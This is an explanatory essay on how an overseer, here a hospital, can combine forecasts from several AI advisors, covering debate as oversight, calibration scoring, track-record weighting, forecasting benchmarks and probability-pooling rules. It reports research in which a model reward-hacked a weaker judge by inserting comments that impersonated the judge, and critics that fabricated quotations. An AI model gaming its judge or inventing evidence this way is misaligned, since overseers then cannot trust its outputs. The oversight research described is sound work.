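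Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) gave language-model agents both shared and private facts without telling them which were which. The group can find the best option only if its members mention what they alone know.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a larger test. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring somebody, making an investment or buying property. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while each decisive fact in favour of the better option was known to only one agent. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. The researchers ran 400 episodes for each model and counted how often the better option won a majority.

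Groups running most models chose the correct option only 17 to 36 percent of the time, although a coin toss would have picked it half the time. Groups running Mythos 5, the best performer, reached about 85 percent. When a single agent had all the facts, it chose correctly nearly every time. The models could therefore use the evidence, but their discussions failed to bring it together. Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, whose members often never mention a fact that only they know, or do not press it once a consensus has formed.

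This experiment resembles the hospital's problem more than a forecasting contest does, because the agents were choosing what to do. But in the experiment the facts made one option clearly better, while the hospital could read everything available and still not know whether the software will fail.

An overseer should therefore not rely on the advisors to tell each other what matters. It is safer to collect every document and give each advisor the complete file. This is especially important if the advisors compete for the best score, because they then have a reason to withhold useful facts.

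One false document in a shared file can mislead every advisor. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, the share of good choices stayed near 85 percent for Mythos 5 and fell to 62 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet models. The hospital should look for a second source for any document that changes a forecast substantially, and tell the advisors that some of the file may be wrong.

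### Debate before a weaker judge

If the advisors still disagree after reading the same file, the overseer can let them argue. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. The judge does not have to be able to solve the problem alone. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

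Debate can fail to settle a disagreement when the arguments are complicated. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) consider debates in which one side breaks its case into smaller claims and the other side picks one to attack. A dishonest debater may be able to choose the claims so that just one is false and neither side can feasibly work out which. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

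The paper's solution is to let the opponent put a probability on each claim instead of having to find the false one. Suppose an advisor's case for deployment rests on 100 claims about the software, all of which must hold. An opponent who expects about one of them to be false, but cannot say which, can give each claim a probability of 0.99. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 claims hold is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The hospital then knows that the case is weak, although nobody has found the flaw. The paper gives a mathematical proof about idealised debaters, so it does not show how well current models would do this.

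#### Experiments with AI judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, the same model in a second role criticised or agreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer without a critic.

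The critic raised the judge's score in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, and they came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

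The critic helped in the pairings where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings where the critic did not help. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from one of the judges in those two pairings, and found that it had done its own checking in at least 67 percent of them when it heard only the proposer, but in at most 31 percent when there was also a critic. The study had only five pairings, and the two conditions were always present or absent together, so it cannot show whether either would be enough by itself.

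Those models had not been trained to win debates, and training can change how a debater behaves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. The model soon learned to get high marks for wrong answers, which researchers call reward hacking. One way it did this was to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60 percent of the way through training, almost every solution contained them.

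Kenton and colleagues then had the same model play a critic, which earned points by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when it trained on the true answers. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

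However, the critics also learned to exploit the judge. With no limit on length, they won almost every time by writing long critiques, so the researchers imposed a word limit. Against an even weaker judge, critics made up quotations from the solutions they were attacking. An overseer who arranges a debate should limit its length and check every quotation against the original.

#### People as judges, and a cooperative alternative

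Debate has also helped human judges, but not enough to make them reliable. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on factual claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims before non-expert human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Hearing one AI argue for one side did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

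Debaters must defend their side even after hearing a good objection. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two advisors instead worked together to find the crux of their disagreement, the specific point that divided them, and could adopt each other's answer. For A and C, the crux is whether the transfer will lose bookings.

The test used 620 expert-level exam questions on which the two advisors initially disagreed and one was right. A weak judge then had to choose an answer.

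| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Each advisor's separate argument | 57.0% |
| The search for the crux | 62.1% |

After a debate, the judge did no better than chance at choosing between the two advisors' answers. The cooperative method, in which the advisors look for the crux of their disagreement, worked better on average. But the advisors then agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. When that answer was wrong, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge rarely rejected it. With more capable judges, debate did slightly better than the cooperative method.

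Someone who always followed the stronger advisor in each pair would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than the judge was after the search for the crux. An overseer who already knows which advisor is usually right may therefore gain little from their discussion.

#### What the hospital can debate

None of these experiments on debate and cooperation tested forecasts, let alone forecasts of what an action would cause. This matters because a judge can test a program or check a step in a calculation, but the hospital cannot check a forecast of 0.30 when it has to decide.

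The hospital can check many of the claims behind the forecast, such as whether 12 of those 40 hospitals really had serious failures and whether the new software uses a different database. Debate is better suited to questions like these than to the probability itself. The hospital could have A and C each write one short critique of the other's case, then verify each claim that could move a forecast across 0.091. Before relying on this method, it could test it on past launches to see whether the critiques expose errors that its own staff had missed.

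### Recording forecasts before any discussion

Discussion can destroy the independence that makes several advisors more informative than one. If A and B raise their forecasts after hearing from C, they may each have found good reasons for concern, or they may have deferred to C, leaving the hospital with one advisor's reasons instead of three.

Carro and colleagues measured this pressure by letting panels of AI judges discuss the debates they had read. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 percent, and discussion lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent.

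In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges were more likely to abandon a correct answer (16.5 percent of the time) than a wrong one (8.6 percent). In panels that mixed different models and personas, they abandoned correct answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 percent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The judges' initial beliefs had been set by instructions, which may have made the wrong ones unusually hard to change. Human judges did not conform in such a damaging way, but discussion after a debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before it and 62.2 percent after.

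Some loss of independence is worth accepting. If A reads a report about lost bookings and raises its forecast from 0.02 to 0.20, the advisors' forecasts become more alike because A has new evidence. The loss is harmful when A changes its forecast only because C disagrees.

The remedy is to record every advisor's forecast and reasons before it sees anything from the others. The hospital can then record the forecasts again after sharing the documents, and once more after the critiques. Carro and colleagues similarly collected each judge's answer and confidence before the debate, after it and after any discussion, so they could tell what each stage had changed. An advisor that revises its forecast should name the document or argument that led to the change. If it cannot, the hospital should keep the earlier forecast.

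The hospital can also check that explanation by opening a fresh session with A and showing it the report about lost bookings without mentioning C. This test wouldn't work with a human expert, who can't forget a colleague's opinion. If the fresh copy also moves to about 0.20, the report was enough to justify the change. If it stays at 0.02, A was probably deferring to C, and the hospital should go back to the forecast A gave before the discussion.

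## What evidence shows which advisor deserves more weight?

After sharing documents and criticising each other's cases, A may still forecast 0.02 and C 0.30. The hospital must then decide how far to trust each, although it knows less about software failures than either. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice in this position could be justified in believing one specialist over another. A novice could judge the issue or the specialists. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, Goldman and his successors chose to judge the specialists because specialists' training gives them too great an advantage over a novice on the issue itself.

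Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the specialists give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other specialists
- appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
- the specialists' interests and biases
- the specialists' track records

Goldman had people in mind. With AI advisors, some of this evidence is weaker and some is easier to collect.

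### Arguments, agreement, credentials and interests

Goldman calls a claim esoteric if only a specialist can check it. Most of a specialist's premises are esoteric, so a novice can rarely accept a conclusion just by following the argument. But if the novice watches two specialists debate, and one rebuts every point while the other rebuts none, Goldman thinks the novice has some reason to believe the first knows more. He puts much less trust in quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

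Even a full set of rebuttals from an AI advisor is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a judge who had read a debate did no better than chance at choosing between the two advisors' answers. The hospital can still check for itself the claims that don't require expert knowledge to assess.

Agreement from other advisors can also mislead. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru but adds no evidence. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this example does not always hold. Even if Coady is right, the hospital should not count ten copies of A as ten specialists.

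Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. An AI advisor's closest equivalent is a benchmark score. A high score on a medical exam is weak evidence of skill at forecasting software failures. A ranking on a forecasting leaderboard is better evidence, but it is a track record that someone else compiled, and the hospital should examine it as one.

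An advisor's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because companies may have sponsored the more promising drugs. If the company that sells the scheduling software also supplies advisor B, B's favourable forecast deserves less weight, but a warning from B would deserve more.

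The hospital can test B for this bias by replacing the product's name in the documents with a competitor's and asking again in a fresh session. If B's forecast rises from 0.04 to 0.10, the name was affecting it. This test can't detect a bias that all the advisors share, which Goldman considers harder for a novice to notice than a financial interest.

### Turning a track record into weights

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can use them even when only a specialist could assess a claim at the time it was made, because anyone may be able to check it later. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone standing there on that date will know. The hospital can check forecasts of software failure in the same way if it defined "fails badly" in advance. The launches must also be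 more recent than the advisors' training data, which might otherwise include the results.

Bayes' rule converts such a record into weights. Treat A and B as holding one view, that 3 percent of deployments like this one fail badly, and C as holding another, that 30 percent do. Each new outcome multiplies the odds between the views by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

- A clean deployment multiplies the odds in favour of the 3 percent view by 0.97/0.70, or about 1.39.
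- A serious failure multiplies the odds in favour of the 30 percent view by 0.30/0.03, or 10.

Ten clean deployments therefore favour A and B's view by about 26 to 1 (1.39 to the tenth power). One failure cancels the evidence from about seven clean deployments.

Suppose the hospital initially considers the two advisors equally likely to be right. Its estimate of the probability of failure is then 0.165, the average of their predictions of 0.03 and 0.30. Four deployments without failure at similar hospitals would lower the estimate to 0.088, just under the break-even probability of 0.091. If a fifth deployment failed, the estimate would rise to 0.23.

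When the forecasts vary from case to case, the same rule multiplies each advisor's starting weight by all the probabilities that advisor gave to what happened. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the weight depends only on the starting weight and the advisor's total log score.

The calculation treats the deployments as independent, but results from ten hospitals that run the same version on the same servers are closer to one test than to ten.

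It also assumes that one of the listed views is correct. Suppose neither is, and the true failure rate is 12 percent, so that deploying loses 3.2 on average. In the long run, the hospital would become more and more confident in the 3 percent view, as it would for any true rate below about 12.4 percent, and that view leads to the wrong decision. The hospital can avoid this by including intermediate rates, such as 6, 12 and 20 percent, among the views it compares.

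### Why track records fail for rare disasters

The ten clean deployments are so informative because a 30 percent failure rate would usually have produced a failure by then. If two advisors put the risk of a disaster at 0.1 percent and 1 percent, nearly every case will be clean under either forecast. Each clean case favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so it takes about 330 clean cases to reach odds of 20 to 1.

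| Forecasts compared | Clean cases needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 3% and 30% | 10 |
| 1% and 10% | about 30 |
| 0.1% and 1% | about 330 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | about 3,300 |

For small risks, the number of cases needed is roughly the natural logarithm of the desired odds, divided by the difference between the forecasts. If both risks are ten times smaller, the record must be ten times longer.

The difference between 0.1 and 1 percent can still change the decision. If the loss from failure were 2,000 instead of 100, the break-even probability would be about 0.5 percent, which lies between the two forecasts. But hospitals could not safely find out which forecast is right by deploying 330 times, because if the 1 percent forecast were right, there would be a 96 percent chance of at least one disaster.

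An overseer can learn faster from events that happen more often and on which the advisors also disagree. A put the chance that a trial copy would lose bookings at 0.03, and C put it at 0.45. If trial copies at six different hospitals lost no bookings, the evidence would favour A by about 30 to 1, and no patient's appointment would have been at risk. This would show that A understands lost bookings better than C, but not that A is right about disasters with other causes.

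### Weights from test questions

Roger Cooke's "classical model", from *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), builds a track record before the decision by testing experts on questions with numerical answers that the analyst knows, or will soon know, and the experts do not. For each question, an expert states three values that the answer has, respectively, a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. The hospital could ask its advisors how many appointments each of 20 other hospitals missed in the ninety days after a similar launch.

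A perfectly calibrated advisor should see about 1 of the 20 answers fall below its 5 percent value, 9 between its 5 and 50 percent values, 9 between its 50 and 95 percent values, and 1 above its 95 percent value. Suppose A and C do as follows:

| | Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| A | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |
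| C | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 |

The calibration score comes from comparing the observed share of answers in each range, s, with the expected share, p. The analyst calculates

2N × Σ s × ln(s/p),

where N is the number of questions and the sum runs over the four ranges. The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated advisor would get a result at least this large by chance. (Statisticians find it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) A is badly overconfident, since 8 of the 20 answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90 percent of them.

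Cooke multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. Without the information score, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. If A's information score is 2 and C's is 1, their weights are 0.012 and 0.97, so A gets about 1 percent of the total. Cooke's method also allows a cutoff, below which an expert's weight is zero.

An AI advisor can answer hundreds of test questions in an afternoon, so this method takes much less time with AI than with people. Finding questions that resemble the decision is difficult. An advisor that predicts the number of missed appointments well may still misjudge the chance of a rare breakdown.

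### Weights that change as results arrive

Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert*, takes up Goldman's problem for policy makers, who have to act on climate science or epidemiology without being experts in either. Herrmann wants a method that policy makers can carry out, that predicts well given the experts available, and that rival political groups can accept. The proposed method, which comes from machine learning, is to average all the experts' predictions instead of choosing one expert, and to give each expert less weight as their errors accumulate.

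In the version known as exponential or multiplicative weights, every advisor starts with the same weight. After each result, advisor i has the weight

w = e^(−ηL),

where L is the sum of its penalties so far and η sets how fast the weights react. The next forecast is the average of the advisors' forecasts using these weights.

Suppose the hospital uses the Brier score as the penalty and sets η to 0.3, which suits a run of about 100 launches. The three advisors begin with equal weights and an average forecast of 0.12. If the first launch fails, their penalties are 0.960, 0.922 and 0.490. The weighted average then rises to only 0.13, whereas Bayes' rule would raise it to 0.26. If no launches fail, the average takes 21 launches to drop below the break-even point, compared with two under Bayes' rule.

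Multiplicative weights react slowly here because the method does not assume that any advisor's probabilities are correct. In return, it has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of results, even one that an opponent designed to mislead it. The guarantee concerns regret, which is the combined forecast's total penalty minus that of the best single advisor. With M advisors, T launches, penalties between 0 and 1 and a suitable η, the average regret per launch is at most

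√(ln M / 2T).

For three advisors, regret is at most 0.23 after 10 launches, 0.07 after 100 and 0.02 after 1,000. Herrmann points out that it should be smaller in practice, because outcomes are not normally chosen to fool the forecaster.

The guarantee is weak for the hospital. If the true failure rate were 3 percent, C's forecasts of 0.30 would add 0.27², or about 0.07, to the average Brier score. That is as much as the guarantee allows after 100 launches, so the combined forecast could still be no better than C's. The guarantee is also only relative to the best advisor, so if all the advisors are poor, the combination may be poor too.

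If the penalty is the log score and η is 1, the method is Bayes' rule, and its guarantee is much stronger. With three advisors, the combination gives any sequence of results at least a third of the probability that the best advisor gave it. Its total log score can therefore exceed the best advisor's by at most ln 3, or about 1.1, however many launches there are. An advisor that gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its weight, so the hospital should not accept forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

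Herrmann also expects the method to be politically acceptable because every expert starts with equal weight, anyone can recompute the result, and each group that believes in its own experts should expect them to gain weight. At the hospital, managers who trust A and doctors who trust C could agree on the rule while they still disagree about the software.

### The action nobody took

All these methods learn from outcomes, but the hospital sees only the outcome of the action it takes. Suppose it keeps the old software whenever C gives a strong warning. It will never find out which of those warnings were wrong, because it never deploys the new software in those cases. When A is too optimistic, the hospital deploys and may see the failure, so its records can show false reassurance but not false alarms.

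Herrmann's method avoids this problem if the policy maker's choice does not affect the event that the experts predict. For example, a coastal city dividing its disaster budget between hurricanes and heatwaves will see whether a hurricane comes whatever it decides, so it can score every forecast. But if the hospital decides not to deploy, it cannot observe whether the deployment would have failed. For such cases, Herrmann suggests asking each expert for one prediction per action and treating the result of the rejected action as missing. Some algorithms can handle missing results, with weaker guarantees, but Herrmann leaves open whether they would work here.

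Such algorithms often rely on occasional random choices. Suppose a group of hospitals deploys in one out of every five doubtful cases, chosen by lot, and multiplies the advisors' penalties in those cases by five. An advisor's expected penalty is then

1/5 × 5s + 4/5 × 0 = s,

which is what it would have been if the hospitals had deployed every time. But they pay for this information. If the true risk in the doubtful cases is 0.12, each random deployment loses 3.2 on average. That may be tolerable for scheduling software, but not for an action that could cause a catastrophe.

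Cooke's test questions have the same gap, because analysts can ask only about launches that went ahead. If other hospitals cancelled the launches that looked dangerous, the test will measure only how well the advisors judge launches that looked safe. Those hospitals may also differ from this one, as the troubled hospitals did in the earlier example of the update.

### How AI forecasters score

An overseer that has no record of its advisors' past accuracy can look at public records. A fair comparison gives every system the same questions, because the share a system gets right depends on how hard the questions are, as Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

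ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, which, as Epoch AI notes, prevents a model from having seen the answers in training. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one observed. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

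The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would do on today's questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on both discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so Goldman's test of interests applies to its objection. But readers can check the age of the human forecasts without expertise, and the institute confirms it.

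Good Judgment's other objection, that a system can score well by copying an accurate market price, matters more to the hospital. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and in earlier results GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. No market is trading on whether this hospital's software will fail, so the hospital needs to know how accurate an advisor is without a price to copy.

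The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament series called FutureEval, in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the combined forecast of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below that of ten professionals. The p-value was 0.935, so this difference is not evidence that either team was better. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

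The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professional team's. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −0.26 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 0.3 percent lower than the professionals did (for example, 0.4987 instead of 0.5). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03, which corresponds to a probability about 18 percent lower.

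All 274 bots together scored −12.08 in summer 2026, so leaving out the weaker forecasters removed nearly all of the gap, but only if the selection was fair. If all the bots were equally skilled and differed only by luck, the ten highest scorers would still average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the ten best on the same questions that the professionals answered would therefore have made them look better than they were.

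Metaculus guards against this. In the spring season, its team consisted of the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions that only bots had answered, according to Wilson (2026) in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Metaculus then compared the team with professionals on 99 other questions. It had selected its teams this way since early 2025, and if it did so again in the summer, luck in the selection did not inflate the score of −0.26. An overseer should likewise set weights with one group of past cases and test them on another.

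The spring results also show that those weights should be coarse. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 and much larger teams did worse. Within the top ten, average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 on a different scale, but each had a margin of error of about 4 points either way, even after nearly 300 questions. A record of that length is enough to separate good forecasters from poor ones, but not to justify giving the third-best more weight than the sixth. An overseer might therefore do best to choose a few advisors with good records and start them with equal weights.

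### Does a good record carry over to a new kind of action?

The questions in these tournaments mostly resolve within months and concern events that resemble earlier ones. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely colds and similar infections were to become half as common in the United States by 2040. One answered 7 percent, the other answered 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. The answers are close, but nobody can score them until 2040.

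AI forecasters may be weaker on actions without precedent. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks their great advantage is how quickly they can find historical base rates and analyse details. An unprecedented action offers fewer base rates to find. On ForecastBench, AI systems first matched superforecasters in May 2026, on questions from regular data series. No AI system ranked above them on the market questions, which more often concern one-off events, until July. The gap was only two months, so the weakness may not last. A larger concern for the hospital is that models have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

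A strong general record did not give human forecasters a clear advantage in specialised subjects either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The tournament was mainly about long-term risks, and accuracy over three years may be weak evidence of accuracy over decades.

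An overseer can also get the wrong answer by merging records from different subjects. Herrmann describes a policy maker who expects her favoured experts to do badly on the environment but well on military matters and cyber security. She combines all three into one category called "security", and the experts' success elsewhere earns them influence over environmental policy. The same thing can happen without any bad intent. Suppose A and C have these average Brier scores:

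| | 900 general questions | 40 software launches | All 940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.102 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.118 |

Advisor A has the better overall record, but C has been better at the kind of question the hospital is asking. Keeping separate weights for each subject accounts for this difference, but each weight then rests on a shorter, noisier record. With only 40 launches, a few surprising failures could reverse the ranking.

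The hospital can include its doubts about relevance in the calculation. Suppose the ten clean deployments that favoured A and B's view by 26 to 1 were all ordinary updates, while the hospital would be moving its bookings to a new database. If the record is fully relevant, the probability of failure is 0.04 and the hospital should deploy. If the record is irrelevant, the odds between the two views return to even and the probability of failure is 0.165. If the hospital thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, the probability is about 0.10, and it should keep the old software. It should deploy only if it is at least 60 percent confident that the record of ordinary updates is relevant to a change of database.

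## How can opposing probabilities be combined into one?

After deciding how much weight each advisor deserves, an overseer still needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines several probabilities into one. The choice of rule alone can determine the decision. If the hospital gives A, B and C equal weight, four common rules combine their forecasts of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 into four different probabilities, two above the break-even probability of 0.091 and two below it.

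| Pooling rule | Probability of serious failure | Expected value of deploying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.12 | −3.2 | keep |
| Median | 0.04 | +5.6 | deploy |
| Log-odds average | 0.067 | +2.7 | deploy |
| Bayesian combination, base rate 0.05 | 0.116 | −2.8 | keep |

### The four calculations

The average, which statisticians call the linear pool, multiplies each forecast by its weight and adds the results:

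p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃, where the weights sum to 1.

With equal weights, the weighted average of the three probabilities is (0.02 + 0.04 + 0.30)/3 = 0.12. Weighted averaging is the method people usually choose in practice, according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011).

The median is the middle forecast, 0.04. It would still be 0.04 if C's forecast had been 0.99. With an odd number of equally weighted advisors, the median falls below the break-even point exactly when most of the forecasts do, so acting on the median leads to the same decision as a majority vote.

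The log-odds average converts each forecast to log-odds, averages those, and converts the result back:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) + w₃ ln(p₃/(1 − p₃)).

The three log-odds are −3.89, −3.18 and −0.85. Their average is −2.64, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 14, or a probability of about 0.067. This is lower than the ordinary average because the log-odds scale widens the differences between small probabilities. If A's estimate had been 0.002 instead of 0.02, the ordinary average would have fallen only from 0.12 to 0.114, but the log-odds result would have fallen from 0.067 to 0.032. Philosophers usually call this rule geometric pooling, because it is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

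The Bayesian combination supposes that all three advisors started from the same base rate, here 0.05, and that each then saw different evidence. The base rate corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Dividing an advisor's odds by these starting odds shows how far its evidence moved it:

- A: (1/49) ÷ (1/19) = 0.39
- B: (1/24) ÷ (1/19) = 0.79
- C: (3/7) ÷ (1/19) = 8.14

If the pieces of evidence are independent, these factors multiply to 2.50. The combined odds are 2.50/19 = 0.1316, a probability of 0.116. C's evidence raised the odds more than A's and B's together lowered them.

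This result is very sensitive to the base rate and, surprisingly, a higher base rate lowers it. A base rate of 0.03 gives a combined probability of 0.28, while a base rate of 0.10 gives 0.03. If one launch in ten normally fails, A and B must have seen very reassuring evidence to arrive at 0.02 and 0.04, and C's 0.30 is less alarming.

The other rules are sensitive to the weights. Suppose C gets some of the weight and A and B split the rest equally. The hospital should then keep the old software if C's weight exceeds about 23 percent with the average, 46 percent with the log-odds average, or 50 percent with the median.

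### The situation that each rule fits

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each formula gives exactly the right probability. The average is right when each forecast is correct for one of several alternative cases and nobody knows which case applies. The weights are then the probabilities of the cases.

Multiplying the odds is right when the forecasts are well calibrated and come from independent evidence and a common base rate. The formula must correct for that base rate. Multiplying the three advisors' odds without this correction gives a probability of 0.0004, which would be correct only if half of all launches failed badly.

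Averaging log-odds is appropriate in some less obvious situations. For example, suppose two advisors start from even odds and have independent evidence, but each reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence supports. Halving each advisor's log-odds corrects the exaggeration, and adding the halves combines the evidence. The result is the average of the two reported log-odds.

A different formula applies if the advisors have answered different questions. Suppose A had estimated the risk of failure from lost bookings, B from a server outage and C from staff errors. The hospital would then want the probability that at least one of these happens. If they are independent, it is

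1 − 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.70 = 0.34.

The probability that at least one of the three harms occurs must lie between 0.30, the largest single risk, and 0.36, the sum of all three, however the risks are related. An overseer who assigns each advisor a different kind of risk and then averages their answers will badly underestimate the overall risk.

Tammet and colleagues also show why yes-or-no accuracy cannot be used to find the best rule. For forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8, the average, the log-odds average and multiplied odds give 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63, so all three predict "yes". Likewise, all four of the hospital's results predict that the software will not fail badly, and they lead to different answers only at the threshold that matters to the hospital.

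### Why no rule has every desirable property

Another way to choose a rule is to list the properties it should have and look for one that has them all. Genest and Zidek reviewed this approach in 1986, and Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) and Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2025) cover later work. When no single advisor has all the weight, the two main candidates compare as follows.

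| Property | Average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| If the advisors agree about every outcome, the result agrees with them | yes | yes |
| The result for an event depends only on the forecasts for that event | yes | only if there are just two outcomes |
| Updating before or after pooling gives the same result | no | yes |
| If all the advisors think two events are independent, so does the result | no | no |
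| A single forecast of zero forces the result to zero | no | yes |

When there are more than two possible outcomes, only the average has both of the first two properties. The average lacks the third, so no rule can have all three unless it copies a single advisor.

#### Updating before or after pooling

The hospital's trial copy of one week's bookings shows what the third property means. If the copy loses bookings, A and B will each revise their forecast to 0.40 and C will revise to 0.60, for an average of 0.47. If the hospital instead averages the advisors' original views, including their views about the copy, and then updates the combined view itself, it gets 0.57.

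The results differ because C had given the loss a probability of 0.45, while A had given it 0.03 and B 0.05. Updating the combined forecast therefore raises C's weight from 33 to 85 percent, whereas averaging the revised forecasts leaves it at 33. The log-odds average gives 0.47 in either order, provided the hospital pools the probabilities of all four combinations of results (failure or not, with bookings lost or not).

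Dietrich and List value this consistency because without it somebody could change the result by choosing when to release a piece of information. Elkin and Pettigrew are less convinced. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, and then a newspaper reports that it did. The one who expected the win now has the better record and deserves more weight. Their argument is more persuasive for the hospital, because if C has just predicted something that A and B almost ruled out, going back to equal weights would ignore evidence about who understands the software.

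#### Dividing up the outcomes

A rule without the second property is open to manipulation. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both give "no rain" a probability of 0.5. If they pool "rain" and "no rain" by geometric means, the pooled probability of no rain is 0.5. If they divide rain into heavy and light, about which they disagree, it rises to about 0.515, although both still give it 0.5.

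The same thing could reverse the hospital's decision. Suppose it also asks whether the staff will like the new software, which has no effect on the payoffs:

| | Fails badly | Works, staff like it | Works, staff dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.062 | 0.431 | 0.144 |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.098 | 0.676 | 0.226 |

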